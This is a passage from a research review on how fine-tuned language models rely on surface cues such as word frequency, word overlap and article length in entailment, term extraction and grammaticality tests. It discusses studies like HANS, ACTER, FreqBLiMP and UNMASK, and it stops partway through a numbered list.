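Two control tasks could show whether the network can learn each feature by itself. In one, it would separate rare words from common ones among non-terms, and in the other, it would separate terms from equally frequent non-terms. Reversing the training set, so that it contains only common terms and rare non-terms, would also help. A network that simply favors frequency cues should then learn to label common words as terms. If it learns the frequency rule much more easily in the original direction, it may have learned during pretraining to associate rarity with specialist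 meaning.

The experimenter could then add counterexamples until the training data resembled natural data. In the 1,000-word dataset, 10% of the words contradict the frequency rule, ten times the largest share that Warstadt and colleagues used. On their tasks, 1% was enough to change the preference of most networks, but their linguistic features were simple and their labels had no errors, so this result may understate the influence of frequency on term extraction. Lovering and colleagues cite an entailment dataset in which about 10% of the examples with word overlap contradicted the overlap cue, and BERT still relied on that cue. The share of counterexamples needed for term extraction could be just as high, and only an experiment on terms could measure it.

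## Entailment tests where frequency points the wrong way

Natural language inference is the task on which researchers have come closest to testing word frequency in fine-tuned classifiers. In datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) gives two examples from MNLI. *Finally she turned back to him* entails *She turned to him*, while *You outwitted me* contradicts *You have never outwitted me*. MNLI's third label is neutral, but some other datasets have only two labels, entailment and no entailment.

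A model could often get the right answer by ignoring meaning and predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis has a more common verb than the premise. This relative-frequency rule correctly predicts that *Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol* entails *Whiskey contains alcohol*, because *contains* is more common than *consists chiefly of*, and it correctly predicts no entailment in the reverse direction. But it would wrongly predict that *She whispered to him* entails *She paid him*, because *paid* is more common than *whispered*.

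### A preference that comes before fine-tuning

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether large language models lean towards this rule. They prompted LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B with four worked examples and did no training. Their main test set was Levy/Holt, a collection of short statements like the whiskey pair, each with one verb phrase and two named things. They used only pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction, and included each pair in both orders. Half of the 1,784 test items are therefore entailments, and a model that ignores the order can do no better than chance.

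They estimated how common each verb phrase is from Google's n-gram counts and set aside the third of the items with the smallest frequency differences. Of the remaining items, 972 were frequency-consistent and 220 were frequency-adversarial, so the rule is right 82% of the time. On RTE-1, an older test set with more varied sentences, the counts were 286 and 247, so the rule is right only 54% of the time.

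McKenna and colleagues tested whether the models use the cue by replacing each premise's verb phrase with a random one, which usually destroys the entailment. They also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" so the models could not rely on remembered facts. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM wrongly answered yes 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common verb phrase as when the premise did. LLaMA and PaLM were only pretrained, so this kind of preference can arise without training on entailment labels.

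A manual check found that 9.6% of the pairs with random premises were still entailments by chance. This is more likely when the hypothesis is very general, and general verbs tend to be common, so some of the extra yes answers may have been correct.

The three models also tended to accept any hypothesis they already classified as true, and this bias was stronger than the frequency bias. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their scores were 48 to 74 points lower on items where this tendency gives the wrong answer. On the unaltered Levy/Holt items, they scored about 10 points lower on frequency-adversarial items than on frequency-consistent ones.

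### Fine-tuning on entailment data

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, studied whether fine-tuning strengthens the preference. They defined the frequency bias of a pair as

$$\text{Bias}=\text{Freq}(\text{hypothesis})-\text{Freq}(\text{premise})$$

where Freq is the average corpus frequency of the verbs in a sentence. They took the frequencies from the *WordFreq* library and rescaled them. The table gives the averages for Levy/Holt and for three datasets they used in training. The entailment-graph dataset comes from automatically built networks of which verb phrases entail which. Its hypotheses are false in the real world but still follow from their premises.

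| Dataset | Entailed: premise | Entailed: hypothesis | Not entailed: premise | Not entailed: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | 36.1 | 209.1 | 109.4 | 32.8 |
| Levy/Holt | 10.0 | 24.3 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| RTE | 60.9 | 62.2 | 73.0 | 60.1 |
| MNLI | 69.3 | 72.7 | 69.1 | 65.8 |

In all four datasets, the hypothesis's verbs are on average more common than the premise's when the premise entails the hypothesis, and less common when it does not.

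Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested each model on Levy/Holt before and after training on the entailment graphs, and scored frequency-consistent and frequency-adversarial items separately. The scores are AUC values, which measure how well a model's confidence separates the two labels across all cut-offs. Guessing scores about 50, and a perfect model scores 100.

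| Model | Consistent, before | Consistent, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

All four models did worse on the adversarial items even before fine-tuning, and the gap widened afterward. It grew from 12.3 to 22.7 points for LLaMA-3-8B and from 8.1 to 24.8 points for Mistral-7B.

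Fine-tuning also changed which entailments LLaMA-3-8B missed. Before fine-tuning, the verbs in the missed entailments had an average frequency of 26.3 in the premise and 33.6 in the hypothesis. Afterwards, the averages were 69.2 and 23.5, so the model's mistakes had shifted towards items that the frequency rule gets wrong. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models use frequency as a shortcut and that fine-tuning makes them rely on it more.

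### What the wider gap shows

The gap widened mainly because scores on consistent items rose by an average of 9.4 points across the four models, while scores on adversarial items fell by an average of only 0.3. If fine-tuning had simply made the models follow frequency more closely, the adversarial scores should have dropped clearly, because the frequency rule gives the wrong answer on all of those items.

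LLaMA-3-8B gained 11.2 points on consistent items and 0.8 on adversarial ones. This could be the combined effect of better inference, which adds about 6 points on all items, and a stronger reliance on frequency, which adds about 5 points on consistent items and subtracts about 5 on adversarial ones. Alternatively, the model may have learned more about which verbs are general and which are specific. This would help mostly with consistent items, where the general verb is usually the common one. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

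After training on the other two datasets, LLaMA-3-8B and the DeepSeek model scored within 1.7 points of their original values on consistent items, but 2.8 to 4.3 points lower on adversarial items. This fits a stronger reliance on frequency better than the entailment-graph results do, but the changes are small, and Cheng and colleagues report no margins of error. If their adversarial set had about 220 items, like McKenna and colleagues' set, each adversarial score would have a standard error of nearly four points.

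The frequency cue in MNLI also looks weak. In its entailed pairs, the average frequency is only 5% higher for hypotheses than for premises (72.7 against 69.3), or about 0.02 on the Zipf scale. In the entailment graphs, the average for hypotheses is almost six times the average for premises, or about 0.8 higher on the Zipf scale. The entailment graphs have by far the strongest cue and also produced the largest gaps in the smaller models, which supports Cheng and colleagues' reading. However, they are also the closest to Levy/Holt in format, since both consist of short statements built around a single verb phrase. This could explain why training on them improved the scores so much.

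Average frequency is a poor measure of the cue because a few extremely common verbs can dominate it. The share of pairs that the rule labels correctly would be more informative for MNLI, as it is for Levy/Holt and RTE-1, where McKenna and colleagues' counts provide it.

Consistent and adversarial items also differ in more than frequency. *She won the race* entails *She competed in the race*, although *won* is more common than *competed*. This inference depends on knowing that winning a race requires competing in it, whereas inferring *talk* from *whisper* only requires knowing that whispering is a kind of talking. If many adversarial items are like the race example, they may be harder even for a model that ignores frequency.

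Some adversarial items may also have doubtful labels. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. Having people relabel the adversarial items would show how high a score is realistic.

A better comparison changes the cue and keeps everything else the same. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a cue other than word frequency in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B to choose a diagnosis from a description of a patient. Some descriptions included a suggested diagnosis, which was correct in 70% of the training examples that had one. The fine-tuned model was 65.8% accurate on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% accurate on the same cases with a misleading one. The clinical evidence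 was identical, so the suggestion must have caused the drop. Cheng and colleagues' split cannot support as firm a conclusion about frequency.

### Why general verbs are more common

Cheng and colleagues explain the cue's success with verb pairs from WordNet, a database that links specific words to more general ones. *Whisper*, for example, is a hyponym (a more specific word) of *talk*, and *talk* is its hypernym (a more general word). A simple statement with the specific verb entails the same statement with the general one. On their frequency scale, the specific verbs averaged 4.13 and the general ones 12.18.

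*Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) quotes an explanation from Weeds and colleagues (2004) that almost anything people say about a dog they could also say about an animal, but they use *animal* in many other contexts. *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (2007) predicts more exactly that if a set of specific words covers the meaning of a general word without gaps or overlaps, their frequencies should add up to roughly that of the general word. The Russian word for "flower" and the names of flowers fit this well. But such sets are uncommon, because most words overlap in meaning and many specific things have names of more than one word.

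The rule has many exceptions even for single words. Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde tested it in *More than just Frequency?* (2021) on 106,397 pairs of English nouns from WordNet, leaving out compound pairs such as *dog* and *lapdog*. The more frequent noun was the more general one in 73% of pairs. Verbs may be harder. *HyperLex* (2016) reports that frequency is a strong indicator of which word is more general, but other measures can improve on it, especially for verbs.

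### Telling frequency from generality

A model that prefers common verbs in the hypothesis may be using word frequency as a shortcut, or it may partly distinguish general verbs from specific ones. In simple affirmative statements, inferring a general verb from a specific one is valid, so the model would be correct to make that inference.

Bott and colleagues found the same problem when they tested four automatic measures of generality. One of them, WeedsPrec, calculates how much of one word's typical context also occurs with the other word. They sorted the noun pairs into ten equal groups by how much more frequent the general word was. Three measures, including WeedsPrec, were almost perfect in the first seven groups and mostly wrong in the last two, as was frequency. The fourth, SLQS, is based on how varied the contexts are for the words most strongly associated with each noun. It was less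 accurate overall (65%) but did better than the others in the last two groups. So the test could show which measures depended on frequency only with pairs in which the specific word was more common.

The same analysis would work for a fine-tuned network. A network that only compared frequencies would get nearly all the adversarial items wrong. Cheng and colleagues' models all scored above 57 on these items, so they must have used other information too, though they could still have given frequency some weight.

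A test set with the kinds of pair below could further separate the explanations. Under the generality rule used here, the answer is yes whenever the second verb is more general than the first.

| Premise and hypothesis | Correct answer | Frequency rule | Generality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She whispered to him. She talked to him. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She said it to him. She communicated it to him. | Yes | No | Yes |
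| She whispered to him. She paid him. | No | Yes | No |
| She did not talk to him. She did not whisper to him. | Yes | No | No |
| She did not whisper to him. She did not talk to him. | No | Yes | Yes |

The second and third rows separate frequency from generality. A network that does well on them but fails on the last two can identify the more general verb but doesn't account for how negation reverses the inference. The negated pairs are especially useful because they contain the same verbs as the first row, so the frequencies stay the same and only the correct answers change.

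Real verbs always differ in ways other than frequency, so a stronger experiment would use invented ones. It could adapt the method of Wei and colleagues, who changed how often verbs occurred in the pretraining text. An experimenter would add two invented verbs to that text, define one as a kind of the other, and vary how often each occurs. If the fine-tuned network's answers changed with the counts while the definitions stayed the same, frequency would be the cause. A similar experiment could separate the effects of rarity and specificity in term extraction.

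### Word overlap and the HANS test

Word overlap is a better-studied shortcut in natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS for three versions of it. The rules they targeted accept a hypothesis if

- all its words occur in the premise, as in *The judge thanked the lawyer* and *The lawyer thanked the judge*
- it is an unbroken sequence of words from the premise, as in *The lawyer near the judge slept* and *The judge slept*
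- it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in *If the judge slept, the lawyer left* and *The judge slept*.

The rules give the wrong answer in all three examples. HANS has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the rules are right on half of them. On the other half, BERT and three other models trained on MNLI had accuracy barely above 0% in most cases. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem.

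The evidence that BERT relies on overlap is much stronger than the evidence that newer models rely on frequency. BERT almost always gave the wrong answer that the overlap rules predict, while Cheng and colleagues' models still did better than chance on adversarial items. HANS also controls the wording more tightly. Swapping *judge* and *lawyer* leaves every word's frequency unchanged, so frequency cannot explain the errors.

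Counterexamples to the overlap rules are scarce, which helps explain why models learn those rules. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an automatic system for rewriting MNLI pairs to weaken such cues. At most 2.1% of the rewrites that passed its checks were pairs with full overlap and no entailment.

Dataset designers now sometimes measure overlap before releasing their data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule that assigns entailment to the pairs with the most overlap, contradiction to those in the middle and neutral to those with the least. The rule's F1 score was 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the hard version of the final dataset. Designers could test the relative-frequency rule in the same way.

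### Results on newer models

BERT fine-tuned on MNLI still fails on HANS. Ravuru and Srivastava report accuracies of 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the non-entailed pairs with full word overlap. The last figure varied greatly between training runs (standard deviation 9.8 points). This agrees with *BERTs of a feather*, which found that models with similar scores on ordinary test data can differ widely on HANS.

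Larger models can do much better without fine-tuning. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% with no examples in its prompt and 73.2% with several. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025), Honda and Oka gave five newer models eight examples from SNLI. Small models can still score close to chance, as Gemma 3 1B did in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

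| Model, prompted with examples | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% |
| Phi-4 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.3% |

These scores are averages over entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a model that always followed the overlap rules would score 50%. A score of 75% could mean equal accuracy on both kinds of pair, or perfect accuracy on one and guessing on the other. The results also come from prompting, so they do not show how the same models would score after fine-tuning on MNLI. The best models in the table are from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

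There is less recent evidence on frequency. GPT-4 is the newest commercial model that McKenna and colleagues tested. On Levy/Holt, its F1 score was 74.6 on frequency-consistent items and 69.7 on adversarial ones, compared with 66.7 for always answering yes. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Cheng and colleagues, replicated their experiments, or repeated the frequency split on the leading models of 2026.

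The closest test of recent models is in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for which Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 everyday questions where a familiar association favours the wrong option. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. People usually walk that far, but the car has to be there. Models from four companies got between 3.6% (Gemini) and 36.4% (DeepSeek) of the questions wrong, so strong associations can still mislead recent models. But the questions are not entailment pairs, and Hu and colleagues took the associations from a database of words that people link together rather than comparing verb frequencies.

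## Performance in new domains and on rare words

Researchers selected the frequency-adversarial entailment pairs by sorting test sets by verb frequency. A change of subject can create the same mismatch without sorting. This can happen when a model trained to mark terms in texts on heart failure is applied to texts on corruption, where many of the terms are words like *court* and *financial*.

### Three domains for training, a fourth for testing

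Marciniak and colleagues used ACTER's four domains to test how well models mark terms in new subjects. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to label each token as the beginning of a term, the inside of a term or neither. They trained each model on three domains and tested it on the fourth, which had 50,000 to 58,000 tokens. The score is based on the distinct terms the model finds, so a model gets full credit for a term it marks once, even if it misses every other occurrence.

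When names of people, organisations and so on were excluded, F1 was 0.46 for heart failure, 0.44 for dressage, 0.32 for wind energy and 0.09 for corruption. In the corruption texts, the model marked only 83 phrases and found 44 of the 904 terms. It missed the word *corruption*, which occurs 300 times.

Most studies of ACTER count names as terms, which hides this failure. When Marciniak and colleagues did the same in training and testing, F1 on the corruption texts rose to 0.34. That model found 175 of the 221 names in those texts but only 84 of the 904 other terms.

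Encoders other than RoBERTa-base have the same problem. Marciniak and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven others, including larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All seven did worst on ACTER's corruption domain, with F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.12.

### Lower scores where terms are more common

Marciniak and colleagues also trained a model on all four ACTER domains and tested it on 171 abstracts of computational linguistics papers and three Wikipedia articles. The table orders the eight test sets by how common their terms are in general English. Frequency is the average number of times, in millions, that the words in the terms appear in the trillion-word web collection described in the first section. Overlap is the share of terms that contain a word from a term in the training data.

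| Test set | Frequency | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 30.5 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 22% |
| Wind energy | 40.2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 44% |
| Wikipedia: genotype | 40.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 52% |
| Wikipedia: noun phrase | 43.5 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Dressage | 48.7 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 23% |
| Computational linguistics | 63.4 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 49% |
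| Corruption | 65.2 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 21% |
| Wikipedia: data structures | 95.6 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 50% |

The Spearman rank correlation between frequency and F1, calculated from the paper's tables, is −0.83. For the other seven encoders, it ranges from −0.69 to −0.86. The differences in F1 come mainly from recall. Precision is almost as high on corruption as on dressage, but the model finds a much smaller share of the terms on corruption.

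However, this correlation is based on only eight test sets. Chance would produce one this strong about 2% of the time if the sets were independent, which they are not, because the models share most of their training data. The correlation is −0.8 within the four ACTER domains and −1.0 within the other four sets, but four points would fall in perfect descending order by chance one time in 24.

A single very common word can distort these averages, as it can the verb averages in the previous section. One word with a count of 1 billion raises the average of a 100-word list by 10 million, about the difference between the averages for the heart failure and wind energy terms. Medians, or averages of Zipf values, would describe a typical term better.

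Word frequency also doesn't explain some of the largest differences in performance. F1 is 0.11 on the noun-phrase article and 0.52 on the genotype article, although terms in the noun-phrase article are only slightly more common. Dressage terms are more common than those in either article, and the model found 35% of them.

### Other differences between the test sets

Training vocabulary probably explains part of the genotype result. Thirty-eight percent of the article's terms overlap with terms from the heart failure texts, because genetics and cardiology share words such as *genetic* and *hereditary*. But across all eight sets, the rank correlation between overlap and F1 is only 0.05.

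Overlap with training terms is more informative about individual errors. In the heart failure texts, 33% of the phrases that the model wrongly marked contained a word from a training term, compared with 19% of those it marked correctly. The errors included *cost* and *economic*, which were terms in the corruption texts, and *leg* and *walk*, which were terms in the dressage texts. These words are common in general English, so a preference for rare words can't explain the errors. The model seems to have learned to associate words with labels in one domain and applied those associations in another. However, Marciniak and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate overlap, and the two thirds of errors without overlap may look different.

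The labels may also be less reliable where the terms are everyday words. One person annotated all of ACTER, and in a check on part of the data, annotators agreed with a kappa of only 0.59. Experts can easily agree that *tachycardia* is a medical term, but it is harder to decide whether *justice* is a term in a report on corruption. If the annotator labeled such words inconsistently, even an excellent model would score poorly on them.

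A lack of information about grammar seems a less likely cause. Marciniak and colleagues took a Wikipedia article about the electron, found the phrases whose part-of-speech patterns are typical of terms, and labelled a random half of them as terms. Adding this article to the training data raised recall on wind energy from 0.28 to 0.50 without lowering precision, perhaps because two-noun terms are especially common in that domain. Adding it lowered F1 on corruption from 0.09 to 0.06.

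The training domain also matters. Marciniak and colleagues trained models on one domain at a time and tested them on dressage. The model trained on heart failure, which has the rarest terms, found 13% of the dressage terms, compared with 28% for the model trained on corruption and 34% for the one trained on wind energy. If the heart failure model had learned to label only very rare words as terms, it would miss many of the less rare terms in dressage, which fits its low score. But wind energy terms are rarer than corruption terms, so the wind energy model should then have found fewer dressage terms than the corruption model, and it found more.

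The models sometimes mark a phrase in one sentence but not in another. The heart failure model marked *right ventricular* in 8 of its 19 occurrences. The corruption model marked *financial* in 1 of its 130 occurrences, in a heading in capitals. Corpus frequency alone can't explain these differences, so the context must also affect the decision.

### The same grammar with rarer words

To isolate the effect of rarity on grammar, White and Arase (2026) changed the words and kept the task the same in *FreqBLiMP*. They regenerated all 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP, the grammatical test described in the section on probing, at three levels of word frequency. The nouns, verbs and adjectives have Zipf values of 3.5 to 5.5 in the common version, 2.4 to 3.2 in the rare version and 1.2 to 2.2 in the very rare version. One common pair is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book",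 and a pair with rarer words is "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

They tested seven pretrained models with up to 72 billion parameters, using BLiMP's usual comparison of sentence probabilities. As the words became rarer, the average log probability per word fell steadily, by 2.58 in total. If these are natural logarithms, each word became about 13 times less probable on average. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 2.6 points (Gemma-4-31B) from the common version to the very rare one, although the typical word was about 160 times rarer.

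Very rare words also split into more tokens, raising the average sentence length from 9.7 to 14.0 tokens. This doesn't explain the loss in accuracy, because when White and Arase compared only pairs with nearly the same number of tokens, accuracy still fell by 2.4 points on average, compared with 1.5 without that restriction.

The table gives average accuracy for six of the pretrained models on common words, followed by the change on very rare ones. For some kinds of sentence, the change is much larger than the average. White and Arase measured accuracy both by comparing sentence probabilities and by asking the models whether each sentence was acceptable.

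| What the model has to know | Probability: common | Change | Question: common | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb can be passive | 79.9% | −14.1 | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Whether a verb can drop its object | 66.6% | −1.6 | 87.0% | −14.4 |
| Whether a noun goes with *himself* or *herself* | 97.4% | −7.5 | 97.9% | −8.5 |
| Which noun a verb agrees with, despite a nearby distractor | 65.5% | +9.1 | 82.3% | +5.0 |

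In the first three rows, the answer depends on facts about a particular word. "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because *readjust* takes an object and *flounce* normally doesn't. A model trained on few examples of *flounce* has had little chance to learn this. For agreement, the noun's ending or the verb's form usually gives enough information, even if the word is unfamiliar.

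Rare words can make subject-verb agreement easier. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence *sergeants have* may lead a model to prefer *have*. Replacing *sergeants* with a very rare noun weakens this effect.

Three instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, showed a similar pattern, losing 1.2 to 4.5 points on very rare words when asked directly. Their sentence probabilities are harder to interpret. The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B averaged 58.9% by that measure and 88.3% when asked directly.

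People also struggle with some of these sentences. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge 720 pairs, mostly of types on which the models had done worse with rare words. On those types, the speakers' accuracy fell from 97.7% for common words to 87.7% for very rare ones, and the share of pairs they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. The models lost 6.7 points on the same pairs, and 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended. Unclear sentences therefore account for some of the models' decline, but probably not all.

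### Words a model has met only once

FreqBLiMP estimates word frequency from outside collections of text, which may not match a model's pretraining text. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) instead counted words in each model's own training text. It used 16 small models from the BabyLM Challenge, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote sentences around words ranging from very common ones to ones that occurred only once in the training text.

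The test of meaning swaps two equally rare words between sentences. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". Other tests swap two forms of the same word, such as *sleep* and *sleeping*, or break subject-verb agreement, as in "The strategists analyzes".

Models trained on 10 million words were 32 points less accurate on meaning for the rarest words than for the most common ones, and models trained on 100 million words were 29 points less accurate. The gaps were 20 and 18 points for word forms, and 13 and 8 points for agreement. In the models trained on 100 million words, agreement scores didn't follow word frequency consistently.

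How a model divides words into tokens may explain why agreement scores fall less. If *strategists* becomes *strategist* and *-s*, a model can identify the plural from *-s* without having learned what *strategist* means. Algayres and colleagues tested this by training models on whole words, word pieces or single letters. The letter-based models did best on word forms and agreement, and rare words lowered their scores on those tests only slightly. Larger units generally worked better on tests of meaning.

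### Synonyms and a conflicting result on agreement

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found larger losses in agreement. They replaced nouns and verbs in existing tests with WordNet synonyms that were usually rarer in the pretraining data. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, two from the OLMo family and two from Pythia.

OLMo 7B's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 54.0% at predicting the last word of a passage and from 85.0% to 65.0% at choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. On two BLiMP tests, it fell from 94.7% to 83.1% for determiner-noun agreement and from 89.7% to 76.0% for subject-verb agreement. The other models had similar losses. In all three studies, therefore, rare words reduced performance on meaning, or on facts about particular words, more than on agreement. But White and Arase found that performance on agreement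 was stable or improved, whereas Ruzzetti and colleagues found losses of more than 10 points.

The synonyms may have damaged some of the test items. A language model chose the meaning of each word from WordNet's definitions, and a program then picked one of the synonyms at random and gave it the right ending. Ruzzetti and colleagues used another model to check the new sentences, and it judged that about 95% kept their meaning. That check doesn't show whether the grammatical contrast was preserved. If the new noun has the same form in the singular and plural, for instance, *this* and *these* may both be acceptable. White and Arase recorded grammatical properties such as countability for their words before using them.

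Similarly, when Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced only the verbs, OLMo 7B's accuracy on determiner-noun agreement fell by 4.6 points, even though the determiners and nouns were unchanged. Either an unusual verb makes the rest of the sentence harder for the model to process, or the replacements introduced other problems.

The two studies also start from different baselines. Ruzzetti and colleagues compared the original sentences with altered ones, so the performance losses they measured include any harm from the alteration itself. White and Arase compared three sets of newly generated sentences. They found that regenerating BLiMP, even with common words, lowered accuracy for six of the seven pretrained models, and the median drop across all seven was 1.6 points.

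Ruzzetti and colleagues' other analysis is closer to White and Arase's result. They left the sentences unchanged and compared accuracy on test items according to how common their word sequences were in the pretraining data. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for common sequences on a test of everyday physical knowledge, but only marginally higher on grammar. Overall, the evidence suggests that rarity has a small effect on agreement in large models and possibly a larger one in small models.

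### Length as a competing explanation

Classifiers fine-tuned on one dataset can fail badly on another for reasons other than word frequency. None of these experiments on rare words tested classifiers that way. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to detect fake news in Urdu and English and sarcasm in English. The table compares the model's accuracy on held-out texts from the training dataset with its accuracy on a different dataset for the same task.

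| Trained on | Tested on | Same dataset | Other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact | 92.9% | 50.1% |
| Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3% | 77.3% |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| ISOT (English news) | WELFake | 100% | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval Irony | 78.7% | 64.0% |

The model trained on Ax-to-Grind labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles as fake, although only half of them were. Haroon reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for this test, but the counts in the paper give about 0.34. The lower figure matches the F1 score for real articles alone.

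Haroon attributes the failure to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words, so a model that learned to treat long articles as fake would label nearly all the articles there fake.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Haroon also trained a model on Ax-to-Grind articles cut to 50 words, and its F1 on the same dataset was 0.922, barely below the original 0.929. The model therefore didn't need the full difference in length, but it could still have used length as a cue, because many fake articles would now have exactly 50 words while the average real one would still be shorter. Haroon didn't test this model on Notri-Fact, which would have been more informative.

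Length is an even less convincing explanation for the English results. The model received only the first 256 tokens of each article, and WELFake articles average 1,127, so most of the difference in length was cut off. Publishers' styles seem a better explanation. All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, and a simple classifier based on word counts also reached 100% on that dataset.

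*Truth over Tricks* (2025) reports a more controlled test, in which the researchers added the misleading cues themselves. Fine-tuned misinformation detectors readily learned these cues. After training on data in which sentiment predicted the label, detectors became up to 26.7% more accurate at classifying sentiment. Large language models without fine-tuning were worse at detecting misinformation, but the added cues affected them much less.

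These results are a reason for caution about the corruption texts. A large drop in performance on new data shows that something the model relied on has changed, but it doesn't identify what changed. Length could also affect term marking, which is another reason to compare common and rare terms that are split into the same number of pieces.

### Trouble with rare words and rarity as a rule

A model that has learned too little about rare words has a different fault from one that has learned a rule about rarity. This distinction also arose in the verb experiments of Wei and colleagues. Suppose two term-marking models each label 400 words, 100 of each kind in the table.

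| Kind of word | Model with poor knowledge of rare words | Model that favours rare words as terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rare terms | 60% correct | 90% correct |
| Rare non-terms | 60% correct | 60% correct |
| Common terms | 90% correct | 60% correct |
| Common non-terms | 90% correct | 90% correct |

Both models are 75% accurate overall. The first is 60% accurate on rare words and 90% on common ones. The second is 75% accurate on both, so comparing its accuracy on rare and common words would show no effect of frequency. A researcher would have to score terms and non-terms separately to detect the rule.

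The studies of pretrained models show the first kind of fault. They can't reveal a preference for rare words as such, because the two sentences in a pair usually contain the same words or words of similar frequency. White and Arase's results also make it unlikely that the term-marking models failed on corruption because its words were hard to process, since the corruption terms are on average about twice as common as the heart failure terms, and more common words should be easier to process.

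The models miss common terms, which fits a preference for rare words. That preference should also lead them to mark rare words that aren't terms, but there is little evidence that they do. Marciniak and colleagues' test is lenient on such errors because it counted terms from other fields as correct. For example, a model gained credit for marking *p-value* in a cardiology text.

A model might also miss common terms because it reads one sentence at a time, and a single sentence may not show that the whole text is about corruption. Without that context, *justice* looks like an ordinary word, and leaving it unmarked is a sensible guess. The model could base that guess on the word's frequency or on its general meaning.

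Scores for individual words would be a stronger test than averages for eight datasets. Within each domain, researchers could report the share of terms found and the share of non-terms wrongly marked as terms at each level of Zipf frequency, with separate figures for words that were terms in the training data. If both shares rose as words became rarer, even among words the model had never seen in fine-tuning, there would be much stronger evidence that the model is biased toward rare words.

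## Changing the cue and watching the prediction

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a cue is to change only that cue and see whether the output changes. Comparing existing examples gives weaker evidence because they differ in many ways. Researchers can change a cue in the text, in the network's internal vectors or in its training data. Word frequency is hard to change in any of these.

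### Editing cues out of the text

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the first kind of test in a procedure called UNMASK. They applied it mainly to BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o, a large language model, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that is true or false for any sentence pair, such as whether the two sentences share more than two words. On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after checks for faulty and duplicate rules.
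2. A program runs the rules on 5,000 training pairs and looks for associations with a label. A rule has to pass on 70% of the pairs and again on the other 30%. The program then keeps the ten rules that best combine a strong association with wide coverage.
3. The program finds pairs where the cue suggests one label but the correct label is another. A rule goes on to the last stage if the model predicts the cue's label more often on these pairs than when the cue is absent.
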